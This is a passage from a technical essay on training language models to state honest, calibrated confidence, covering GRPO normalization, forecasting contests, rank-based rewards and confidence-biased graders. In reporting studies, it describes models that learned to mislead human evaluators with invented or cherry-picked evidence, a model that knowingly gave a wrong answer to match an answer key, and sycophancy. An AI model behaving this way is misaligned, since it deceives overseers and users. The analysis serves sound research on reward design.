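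Developers adopted the division for right-or-wrong rewards, where it does much less harm. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with such rewards GRPO still maximizes an increasing function of the chance of a right answer, so the division doesn't change which answer is best. It changes how much each problem contributes to training. Bay and Yearick calculate that on the Big-Math problems, it raises the contribution of the easiest and hardest ones from 13.9% to 24.7%. The effect on accuracy can be negligible. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics problems reached 52.6% accuracy with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the division or the usual adjustment for response length.

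When a model reports confidence in its own answers, the responses in a group may not all share an outcome. If some say "Tisza" and others "Sava", the group contains both right and wrong answers, and the same standard deviation applies to all of them. In a large group the share of right answers hardly varies, so dividing by the standard deviation mostly changes the size of the update. But if every response says "Tisza", they are all right or all wrong together, like forecasts of one event, and the distortion returns.

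RLCR avoided this problem. Damani and colleagues removed the division, citing the Polymarket work, and sampled 32 responses per question. RLCR's extra point for a right answer does not interfere with the Brier score. When all the answers agree, the extra point is the same for every response, so subtracting the mean cancels it. The Brier score keeps its original incentive whether or not the answers agree.

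The GRPO formula that Wang and colleagues give for training with RLCR still includes the division, which may have contributed to their model's flat AUROC. They attribute the flat AUROC to the model's narrow range of stated confidence.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also keeps the division, but normalizes the rewards for correctness and confidence separately. Its absolute-error reward already gives gains and losses equal weight, so the division causes less distortion. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing the division when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the model's score for expressing uncertainty faithfully by an average of 0.06.

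### A checklist for the algorithm

1. **Normalization.** Subtract a baseline, but do not divide by a standard deviation computed separately for each group. Check too for a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting version. It can pull reports away from the belief, although Bereket and Leskovec got good calibration with a small one. Their artificial questions make a cheap test of the planned settings, because the true probabilities are known and the model is only a table.

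2. **Clipping.** PPO and GRPO limit how much one batch of responses can change the model. Bereket and Leskovec tried a loose and a very tight limit on the artificial questions. ECE stayed at or below 0.008 for the three algorithms without the division, so this kind of clipping seems safe. Clipping the score itself can create a new incentive to exaggerate. Ye and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score is no longer proper if the program treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. For a yes-or-no event, a model that is more than about 99.7% sure then does best by reporting 100%.

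3. **Group size.** Larger groups do not remove the distortion from the division, but they make it more likely that a group includes an unusual confidence level. If a model writes "60%" in only 5% of its responses, a group of eight has a 34% chance of including one, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. Without such a response, the group cannot show that 60% would have scored better.

4. **Dropped prompts.** Some programs discard a group if all its responses get the same reward. This is harmless if the reward includes the confidence score, because such a group would not have changed the model anyway. It is not harmless if the program looks only at correctness. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that the remaining groups make hard questions look easier than they are and easy questions look harder. If each of eight answers has a 10% chance of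 being right, an average of 17.6% are right in the groups that remain, so a proper score teaches the model to report about 18%. With 32 answers per group, the figure is 10.4%. Many groups can be affected: for Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that all eight answers would be right or all eight wrong in 44% of groups.

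## Avoid paying for rank: contests between forecasters and between samples

A proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy when each forecaster's reward is the score itself, but not when the whole reward goes to whoever scores best. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If all ten report 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports 71% instead, that forecaster has the best score whenever the event happens, and so has a 70% chance of winning.

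This is exaggeration, and all ten forecasters have the same reason to do it. The others can answer 71% with 72%, and so on until everyone reports 100%. They then tie whether or not the event happens, so each again has one chance in ten of winning. A forecaster who now reports anything lower, even 99%, wins alone if the event doesn't happen, which has probability 0.3. This is contrarian reporting. The forecaster still thinks the event is likely, but gains more from being right alone than from being right along with nine others.

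*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if enough forecasters in such a contest share one belief, they all report either 0% or 100% in equilibrium, in proportions close to that belief. With ten forecasters and a belief of 70%, seven report 100% and three report 0%, and each wins with probability 0.1. A forecaster who switched from 100% to 0% would win with probability 0.3/4 = 0.075, one who switched the other way would win with probability 0.7/8 = 0.0875, and one who reported anything in between would never win. The ten reports average 70%, but each differs from the shared belief by at least 30 percentage points.

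Ten samples from one model all follow the same policy, so they cannot arrange in advance which will state 100% and which will state 0%. In equilibrium, each sample chooses at random. The formulas imply that the model would state 100% about 71% of the time and 0% the rest of the time. A user who sees only one sample would always get one of these two extreme forecasts, even though the event is uncertain.

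### The contest model

Human forecasters usually have some private information, so their beliefs differ. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyze this case with the setup of their reputation model, in which each forecaster combines a public mean μ (precision ν) with a private signal s (precision τ). The prize now goes to the forecaster closest to the outcome x. With a very large number of forecasters, someone who forecasts c wins only if x turns out to be c, and then shares the prize with everyone else who forecast c. The expected payoff is therefore proportional to

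(probability density of x = c, given s) / (density of rival forecasts at c when x = c)

The numerator peaks at the honest forecast, so a small move from there barely lowers it. The denominator falls steadily as c moves away from the public mean, because rivals also give some weight to that mean and few of them land on an unusual value, even when it is correct. A small move from the honest forecast, away from the public mean, therefore always raises the ratio.

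The table shows this for μ = 0, ν = τ = 1 and a signal of 2, when all rivals are honest. Each figure is relative to the honest forecast of 1.

| Forecast | Chance of being right | Rivals sharing the prize | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.45 |
| 2 (the raw signal) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.65 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.45 |

Against honest rivals, this forecaster does best by ignoring the public information altogether. But if the rivals exaggerate too, they crowd less around the public mean, and there is less to gain from moving away from it. If everyone puts weight C on the signal and 1 − C on the public mean, nobody wants to change when νC² + τC − τ = 0. The solution is

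C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

With ν = τ = 1, C is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecast. A forecaster with a signal of 2 reports 1.24 in the contest, but would report 0.5 to an evaluator who rewards apparent skill and expects honesty. The contest raises the mean squared error only from 0.50 to 0.53, and anyone who knows the rules can recover the signal from the forecast.

The distortion depends on the shared prior. Without public information, honest forecasters would report their signals, which center on x wherever x is. The same number of people would share the prize for every correct forecast, so forecasters would gain nothing by moving away from their signals. Samples from one model are at the other extreme. They draw on almost all the same information, so they are more like the ten forecasters with identical beliefs.

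Field evidence on exaggeration is mixed. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies in which high forecasts were too high and low forecasts too low, as the contest model predicts. Marinovic and colleagues report that two studies of financial analysts found exaggeration, while a study of analysts' stock recommendations found signs of herding.

Contest winners have been more direct about their methods. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who estimated the chance of winning as the probability of being accurate divided by the density of competitors with similar predictions, which is almost exactly the formula above. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, built one model of the games and another of what rivals would submit, then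 searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

### Do more questions make a contest honest?

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that strategic reporting does not always fade as the number of questions grows. Many organizers assume that it does, because luck averages out. In the paper's example, the forecaster with the highest total Brier score wins. One forecaster knows the true probability of each event, while the others know only that each outcome is equally likely on average.

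With one event and two forecasters, the informed one reports 100% for the likelier outcome and the uninformed one reports 0% or 100% at random. If the likelier outcome has a 70% chance, the informed forecaster wins 60% of the time.

With two events, both forecasters randomize their reports. Suppose the more likely outcome of each event has a 60% chance. The informed forecaster reports 50% for both events 37.5% of the time. Otherwise, they report 100% for the more likely outcome of one event, chosen at random, and 50% for the other event. The uninformed forecaster reports 50% for both events three-quarters of the time, and otherwise reports 25% or 75% for each event at random. The informed forecaster wins about 56% of these contests and never reports the true 60%.

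In a contest with many events, a forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to *hedge*, which means reporting probabilities closer to 50% than they believe. Suppose the informed forecaster is 90% sure of the outcome of every event, and a rival reports 50% throughout. Reporting 90% beats the rival as long as fewer than 30% of the events are surprises. Reporting 70% gives a worse expected score but beats the rival as long as fewer than 40% are surprises. Monroe and colleagues prove that in this setting no equilibrium is close to truthful, however many events there are.

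The proof shows that hedging helps, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large. With 32 events, a forecaster who honestly reports 90% would lose to this rival only about 0.08% of the time, so hedging could improve the result by almost nothing. A human competing for a prize might still hedge, but so small a difference in reward would barely affect a training algorithm.

Monroe and colleagues also give conditions under which two forecasters report almost truthfully. Each must be quite uncertain about the difference between their total scores and must put their own chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. A slightly better score on one event then raises the chance of winning by a nearly constant amount per point, so maximizing the chance of winning is almost the same as maximizing the score. The bound on how far a report can differ from the forecaster's belief shrinks with the fourth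 root of the number of events, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many events.

More events can also undermine these conditions. If one forecaster is slightly better, a long contest makes that forecaster nearly certain to win, so the two are no longer evenly matched. Adding a third strong competitor again encourages risk-taking, because each forecaster then has to beat the better of two scores. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, so that they don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

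### Contests that keep reports truthful

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for choosing the winner can make honest reporting strictly best. Such a rule can only ever produce a handful of results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some reports must do equally well. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins with probability

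1/n + (1/n)(own score − average score of the others)

These probabilities always add up to 1. Because the chance of winning rises linearly with the forecaster's own score, the report that maximizes the expected score also maximizes the chance of winning. If the score is 1 minus the squared gap and all ten forecasters who believe 70% report honestly, each wins with probability 0.1. A forecaster who switches to 100% while the others stay honest lowers their chance to 0.091.

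A simpler lottery would make each forecaster's chance of winning proportional to their score. This would bias reports toward the less likely outcome, because each score is divided by the total score, which differs between outcomes. Dividing by a group's standard deviation in GRPO causes a similar problem, but usually biases reports toward the more likely outcome.

Keeping forecasters honest this way leaves much of the outcome to luck. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of ten wins at most 20% of the time. For several independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The chance that the best forecaster wins then approaches 1 as the number of events grows. Honest reporting remains strictly best if forecasters also believe the events are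 independent. The score has to be bounded, which rules out the logarithmic score unless the organizer caps it.

### Why subtracting a group mean does not create a contest

**Subtracting a group mean from each response's own proper score does not create a contest**, so GRPO does not pay for rank just by comparing responses within a group. The central term of the lottery above, a forecaster's own score minus the average of the others' scores, comes from a payment rule that Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in 2004. The same term is the RLOO advantage, and GRPO without the division differs from it only in scale.

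The rule is truthful because a forecaster's report has no effect on the amount subtracted. If nine samples report 70% and the tenth moves from 70% to 71%, the other nine scores stay the same, while the tenth sample's expected Brier score and expected RLOO advantage both fall by 0.0001. The advantages in each group add up to zero, but that alone doesn't make them a contest, because a sample gets no extra reward for finishing first.

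Training results are consistent with this. Most of the models Turtel and colleagues trained this way made better forecasts than the original model. The model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and the best discrimination, and the one trained with the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score.

### When a reward depends on the rest of the group

The argument fails if one response can change the rewards of the others. For example, a developer who wants varied answers might add a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO then trains the model to produce responses that beat one another in a zero-sum contest.

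To raise the average reward of a group, training should credit each response with its own reward plus whatever it adds to the rewards of the others. Subtracting the group mean does the reverse. If a response raises the others' rewards, it also raises the mean that the algorithm compares it with, and so loses by helping them. For a group of G responses, the expected update favors responses according to

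own reward − (effect on the others' total reward) / (G − 1)

Subtracting the mean weakens the diversity bonus. With two responses, both receive the same bonus for being different, so the subtraction cancels it. Two different good answers then get an advantage of zero, the same as one good answer given twice. In larger groups of size G, a bonus based on pairs of responses keeps a fraction (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of its proper weight. This fraction is a third for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight, and it never reaches a half. A designer can compensate by making the bonus larger, but only in groups of more than two and only if both members of a pair receive the same bonus.

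Win rates behave differently. If a response's reward is the share of the group it beats, every win for one response is a loss for another, and GRPO multiplies the weight of this reward by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. The factor is 2 for pairs and 1.14 for groups of eight. Gao and colleagues consider this harmless if the win rate is the only reward, since it then changes only the size of the update. But if a designer adds a win rate to a proper score, the win rate counts for more than intended. The win rate is also not guaranteed to be a truthful reward, even when the update is undistorted.

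Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, by comparing GRPO with their correction, Team-GRPO, which credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. One experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward was higher for common answers but lower for samples that agreed with each other, so the best policy was to match the country's actual distribution of answers. The other experiment used NoveltyBench, which counts the distinct answers a model gives in ten attempts at an open-ended prompt.

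| Measure | Samples per prompt in training | Before training | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error against survey answers | 2 | 0.197 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| Squared error against survey answers | 8 | 0.197 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| Distinct answers in ten attempts | 2 | 4.33 | 2.65 | 4.56 |
| Distinct answers in ten attempts | 8 | 4.33 | 3.51 | 4.55 |
| Quality of the first attempt | 2 | 7.58 | 9.04 | 8.51 |

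With two samples per prompt, the penalty for agreement canceled out and only the reward for common answers remained. The GRPO model learned to give the majority answer, and on 97% of the test questions at least 90% of its samples agreed. Its answers on NoveltyBench became individually better but much less varied. In a smaller experiment with four possible answers, the theory also closely predicted the final probabilities in all 12 runs for which it gave a formula.

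These experiments did not involve stated confidence, but the theory applies to any reward that depends on the group. For example, a designer might add a bonus for varied confidence levels because models tend to state only a few. With two samples per prompt, the bonus would have no effect under GRPO.

The calibration reward in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also depends on other responses, because it uses the group's share of right answers. This doesn't create a contest between responses, because the reward trains only the stated confidence, which cannot change that share. If the reward also trained the answers, it could favor responses that make the others look badly calibrated.

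Team-GRPO does not fix a flawed reward. Suppose the designer rewards a pair of forecasts for the better of their two Brier scores. The pair does best if one response reports 100% and the other 0%, because one of them is then always perfect. An algorithm that correctly optimizes this reward will teach the model to report those two extremes.

### Leaderboards, win rates, best-of-n and market prices

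A comparison is safe if the reward is the model's own proper score minus something its report cannot change. It becomes an unsafe contest if the reward depends only on the order of the scores.

| Comparison | Version that creates a contest | Truthful version |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | Only the top place counts | Reward the average proper score |
| Pair of responses | Reward the one with the better score | Reward the difference between the scores |
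| Best of n samples | Reward only the sample selected | Score every sample |
| Market price | Reward any score better than the market's | Subtract the market's score |

**Leaderboards.** Paleka and colleagues point out that many forecasting questions depend on the same few events. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. Nine models report 50% on every question and receive a Brier penalty of 0.25 on each. The tenth model treats one side's victory as certain, so its penalty is either 0 on every question or 1 on every question. Its expected penalty is 0.5, twice the others', yet it tops the leaderboard half the time.

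Developers who release or build on whichever model ranks first will tend to select overconfident models, even if no model is optimizing for rank. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make consistent bets of this kind, because the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. They recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that one lucky guess cannot decide the ranking.

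**Pairwise win rates.** When two responses forecast the same event and the better score wins, the higher forecast wins whenever the event happens. With a belief of 70%, a response that reports 100% beats any lower forecast 70% of the time. If both report 100%, they tie, which counts as half a win, and lowering one report would reduce its win rate from 50% to 30%. Pairwise win rates therefore reward exaggeration but, unlike a single prize for ten forecasters, give no reason to be contrarian. All the responses end up at 100%, even in a large group. Using the difference between the two scores as the reward removes the problem, but it requires a known outcome, which a person choosing between two chatbots often doesn't have.

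Some developers use **best-of-n selection**: they sample several responses, keep the one with the highest reward and train the model to imitate it. When the responses are forecasts, this rewards luck. Suppose the samples range from 60% to 80% and the event has a 70% chance. The developers keep the 80% forecast if the event happens and the 60% forecast if it doesn't, so the forecasts they keep average 74%. The next round of training starts from forecasts that are too high and more spread out than before.

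Selecting answers by stated confidence creates a different contest, which can reward overstatement. Suppose a program submits only the answer with the highest stated confidence, and only that answer receives a reward. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being correct and a competing sample states 70%, reporting 60% earns nothing. Stating 71% gets the answer selected, with an expected RLCR reward of 0.36 − 0.11² ≈ 0.35. RLCR is truthful only if every response receives its own score, selected or not. Giving the whole group the best member's score doesn't help either, because all the rewards are then equal and provide no training signal for GRPO.

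**Market prices.** A model can score well by copying the human crowd's forecast, so Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much better the model forecasts than the crowd. If the measure is the model's proper score minus the score of a market price fixed in advance, honest reporting stays optimal and copying the price scores zero.

A reward for simply beating the market is very different, because it can favor a dishonest report. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and faces a rival who reports 90%. The same problem arises when the forecaster is a model and the rival is a market price. By the model's estimate, an honest report of 80% has a 20% chance of beating the price, because it wins only if the event doesn't happen. Any report above 90% wins if the event happens, so it has an 80% chance. The reward therefore favors a report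 above the market price, even though the model's estimate is below it.

Rewarding the model with its trading profit can also distort its reports. Suppose the model buys shares in proportion to the gap between its stated probability c and the price m, and each share pays 1 if the event happens. If the model's actual belief is p, its expected profit is proportional to (c − m)(p − m), which rises with c whenever the model thinks the price is too low. At a price of 60% and a belief of 70%, reporting 100% earns four times the expected profit of reporting 70%. Rewarding the model with the price's Brier score minus its own avoids this problem, because the expected reward is (p − m)² − (p − c)², which is highest at c = p.

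## Correct human and learned graders that favor confident answers

When graders can't check the answers, they reward the reply that seems right, and they judge that partly by its stated confidence. A rater who doesn't know whether the Tisza or the Sava is longer may assume that a model claiming 90% confidence knows more about rivers than one claiming 60%.

It is often reasonable to assume that a confident answer is more likely to be right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Suppose a rater sees one answer of each kind and knows that exactly one is right. If the errors are independent, the unhedged answer is right 73% of the time, so it is the better choice. But training a model on such choices causes a problem, because the model can drop the hedge without improving the answer.

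### From raters' choices to an overconfident model

Preference training can greatly amplify a mild taste for confidence. Developers fit the reward model R to raters' choices between pairs of responses by minimizing

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in reward into a probability. If raters choose the more confident of two otherwise identical responses 60% of the time, the best fit gives that response a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

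Developers then train the language model on this reward, usually with a KL penalty of strength β. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds of the confident version rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally wrote the two versions equally often would then write the confident one 98% of the time. Real training usually stops before this optimum, but it still makes the confident version more likely.

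The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives an early example. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probability that the pre-trained model gave to its chosen answer closely matched how often that answer was right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After later training that included reinforcement learning, the ECE rose to 0.074. Both figures measure the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, not confidence it stated in words.

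Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. They took prompts from RewardBench, each paired with a better and a worse response, and added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10. They then attached a random high number (7 to 10) or low number (0 to 3) to each response. The table shows results for two reward models and for Tulu 2, a language model trained directly on preference pairs, whose own probabilities can serve as a reward.

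| Comparison | ArmoRM 8B | Llama 3 8B reward model | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better response, no confidence attached | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Prefers the better response when it has low confidence and the worse one has high | 41% | 48% | 64% |
| Prefers high confidence on the same better response | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Prefers high confidence on the same worse response | 87% | 94% | 59% |

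The last row is evidence of bias, because a worse response should not earn a higher score for claiming to be certain. The third row is not, because a grader should prefer high confidence on a good response. The second row gives an idea of the effect's size, since attaching misleading numbers made ArmoRM choose the worse response more often than the better one. The two responses in a pair can differ in length and tone, so "better" does not always mean factually correct.

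Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO and the Llama 3 reward model to see how this bias affects a language model. In one version, no prompt asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model graded the score along with the answer. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets, with the model reasoning before it answered.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average stated confidence (estimate) |
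|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 58% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 93% |
| PPO, no confidence requested | 64% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO, reward model grades the confidence | 64% | 0.35 | 0.54 | 99% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if it is overconfident at every level. By this estimate, confidence rose to near certainty only when the biased reward model's input included it. Mistral 7B already averaged about 96%, so its confidence had little room to rise.

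Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO are mixed, although they describe it as harming calibration. Across two models, two prompting styles and six datasets, PPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in 13 of 24 comparisons, often because accuracy improved. The evidence against the reward model is stronger in the version of PPO where it graded the confidence directly.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

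A confidence score at the end of a response is only one way to make it seem right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whole arguments and programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote solutions to programming problems. The researchers knew the right answers, but the 45 human evaluators did not. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and could write and run their own tests on the programs.

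The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and the other on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with a person's judgment was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people.

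| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. When the reward came from judgments of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for its answers. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but avoided the mistakes people usually look for.

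A proper score does not solve this problem if the evaluators' verdicts replace the answer key. The model then scores best by reporting the probability that evaluators will approve its answer. After the model was trained on general comparisons, evaluators approved 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. Suppose they also approve 90% of right answers. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the best report is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.702 = 76%. With the earlier approval rate, it would have been 60%. As the model gets better at persuading evaluators that wrong answers are right, the best-scoring report rises further above its honest confidence.

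Wen and colleagues also asked evaluators how confident they were, and more of them became certain that wrong outputs were right. But the payment for judging programs encouraged evaluators to exaggerate their confidence. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one earned $1. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one earned $2. An evaluator who was 60% sure would therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%. The researchers deliberately discouraged undecided answers, and they warn that the evaluators' confidence is not a true probability.

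### Whether the bias persists

Current models still give most of their wrong answers without a hedge. *Wrong with Confidence*, published in November 2026, found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. When a prompt left out what it referred to, 52.0% of the attempted answers were wrong, yet only 27 of 471 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

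Models can become overconfident even without preference graders. Damani and colleagues produced a badly overconfident model with a program that checked answers against a key and ignored confidence. Lee, Hwang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about graders in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), which tested models used as judges. All the judges, including GPT-4o, tended to mark down answers that expressed confidence or doubt, and they penalized doubt more.

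Judges penalize hedged answers even when they understand the hedges. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) asked Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, what probability a hedged sentence conveyed. The model gave high probabilities for phrases such as "almost certain" and "highly likely" and lower ones for weaker phrases.

Model judges still favored confident answers in 2025, and the behavior this bias would produce was common in late 2026. A designer should still test the grader they plan to use, because the three graders Leng and colleagues tested differed widely. The test needs only pairs of responses with confidence scores attached.

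### Exaggeration and herding

A grader may reward confidence itself, or it may reward answers that match its own. The first leads models to exaggerate their confidence, and the second leads to herding, which AI researchers call *sycophancy* when a model tells users or raters what they want to hear. Suppose a model gives the Tisza a 60% chance of being the Danube's longest tributary and the Sava 30%, while the rater is fairly sure it is the Sava. Rewarding confidence would push the model to report more than 60% for the Tisza, while rewarding agreement would push it to favor the Sava.

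| The grader likes | Reply it favors | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "The Tisza, 95% sure" | The confidence is 35 points too high |
| Agreement | "The Sava, 30% sure" | The model gives an answer it thinks is probably wrong |
| Both | "The Sava, 95% sure" | The answer is probably wrong and the confidence is 65 points too high |

In the second row the confidence is perfectly honest, so a calibration test would not detect the herding. A designer has to measure the two biases separately, by changing the stated confidence while keeping the answer fixed to see whether the grader favors confident answers, and by changing the opinion in the prompt while keeping the facts fixed to see whether the model adapts its answer to the user.

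According to Hörner and Onuchic's summary in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that human preference data favor responses that match users' beliefs, and that training on a model of those preferences can sometimes make a language model less truthful. For a similar reason, forecasters in Ottaviani and Sørensen's reputation model shift their reports toward what the evaluator expects.

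A model can also defer to an answer key that it thinks is wrong. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training episode in which Claude Fable 5.2 knew that a published answer was incorrect but expected the answer key to match it. The model reasoned that an honest answer would be punished, so it gave the published one. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2.

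### A judge who knows little can sometimes keep an expert honest

Comparing two answers does not always lead to herding. Hörner and Onuchic model a judge choosing between two chatbots, only one of which has the source or tool needed to answer the question.

1. The true answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker, the expert, knows it. The other, the quack, knows nothing about it. The speakers know which of them is the expert, but the judge thinks either is equally likely to be.
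2. Both speakers name a number at the same time. Each wants only to be chosen.
3. The judge receives a private signal equal to the true answer plus a random error. The error is never larger than ε̄, and all errors up to that size are equally likely. A number is plausible to the judge if it lies within ε̄ of the signal.
4. The judge chooses a speaker and wants to choose the expert.

Suppose the expert tells the truth and the quack names a number at random. The true answer is always plausible, so if only one number is plausible, the judge knows that whoever named it is the expert. If both are plausible, the judge loses nothing by breaking the tie any way they like, because the two speakers name each number equally often and every error is equally likely.

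The quack's chances depend on how the judge breaks ties. A number near 0 is more likely to be plausible than one near −1 or 1, because the judge's signal is more often close to it. The table shows the quack's chances when ε̄ = 0.5.

| Number the quack names | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of being chosen if ties are random | Chance of being chosen if ties favor extreme numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
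| 0 | 50% | 25% | 21% |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 44% | 22% | 21% |
| 1 or −1 | 25% | 12.5% | 21% |

With random tie-breaking, the quack does best by naming 0, the safest answer. Hörner and Onuchic call this pandering. Because the quack prefers this to choosing numbers at random, the original strategies are not an equilibrium.

To remove the incentive to pander, the judge favors the more extreme of two plausible numbers. In one version of the rule, the chance of choosing it rises from 50% when both numbers are close to 0 to 83% when the more extreme one is 1 or −1. Suppose the true answer is 0.6, the judge's signal is 0.3 and the quack says 0. Both numbers are plausible because they are within 0.5 of the signal, and the judge chooses 0.6 about 67% of the time. An extreme number is plausible less often but is chosen more often when both are plausible, so the quack has the same 21% chance of being chosen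 whatever number it names.

The expert then has no reason to lie. An uninformed speaker can't gain by choosing one number over another, but the expert knows which number is sure to be plausible, and reporting any other can only lower the expert's chance of being chosen. The judge chooses the expert 79% of the time, and Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other equilibrium does better, even if the judge commits to a rule in advance or lets the speakers debate.

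This result differs from that of the reputation model, in which honest reporting breaks down, because the payoffs differ. In the reputation model, the speaker's payoff is the evaluator's estimate of their skill, so two equally credible speakers must receive the same reward. A judge who makes a choice can treat them differently.

The expert still tells the truth in less symmetrical cases, but the quack starts to pander. Suppose the judge thinks one speaker has a 60% chance of being the expert, and ε̄ is 0.5. If that speaker is the quack, it names only numbers between −0.67 and 0.67. Hörner and Onuchic predict that a chatbot with a better reputation will give safer wrong answers than one with a worse reputation.

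### How well the model fits preference training

In this model, speakers report answers, not probabilities. Even in the more general version, where the expert is also uncertain, the expert reports a signal about the answer rather than confidence in it. A message is extreme if the judge would not have expected it, so the rule does not justify favoring confident responses. A rater who broke ties in favor of "95% sure" would encourage exaggeration.

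Real raters also don't seem to follow the rule, which requires them to favor the less expected of two equally credible answers. The evidence on sycophancy suggests that they favor answers they already believe. Raters would also have to favor the less expected answer by the right amount. If extreme answers won every tie, the quack in the example would earn 25% by naming 1 or −1, more than the 21% it earns under the correct rule, so it would have a reason to exaggerate.

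The proof requires one speaker to know everything relevant that the other knows. Hörner and Onuchic note that their argument no longer works if the speakers have independent noisy signals. In much preference training, the two responses come from the same model and draw on almost the same information. The closest practical case to the proof's assumption is a comparison between a model that can search for information and one that can't.

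Even then, the game has other equilibria, including one in which both speakers' messages are unrelated to the truth and the judge chooses at random. The theory does not guarantee that training will find the truthful equilibrium. When two answers seem equally credible, designers could ask raters to favor the one they would not have expected. This would work against herding, but it would not encourage models to state their probabilities honestly.

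### Calibrated reward models

Leng and colleagues propose two repairs that need no answer key. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on pairs that differ only in their confidence. It teaches the model to prefer high confidence on the response that raters chose and low confidence on the one they rejected, with the loss

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

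After retraining, the Llama 3 reward model preferred high confidence over low on a worse response 38% of the time, down from 94%. It chose a better response with low confidence over a worse one with high confidence 69% of the time, up from 48%. Its accuracy on responses without stated confidence hardly changed.

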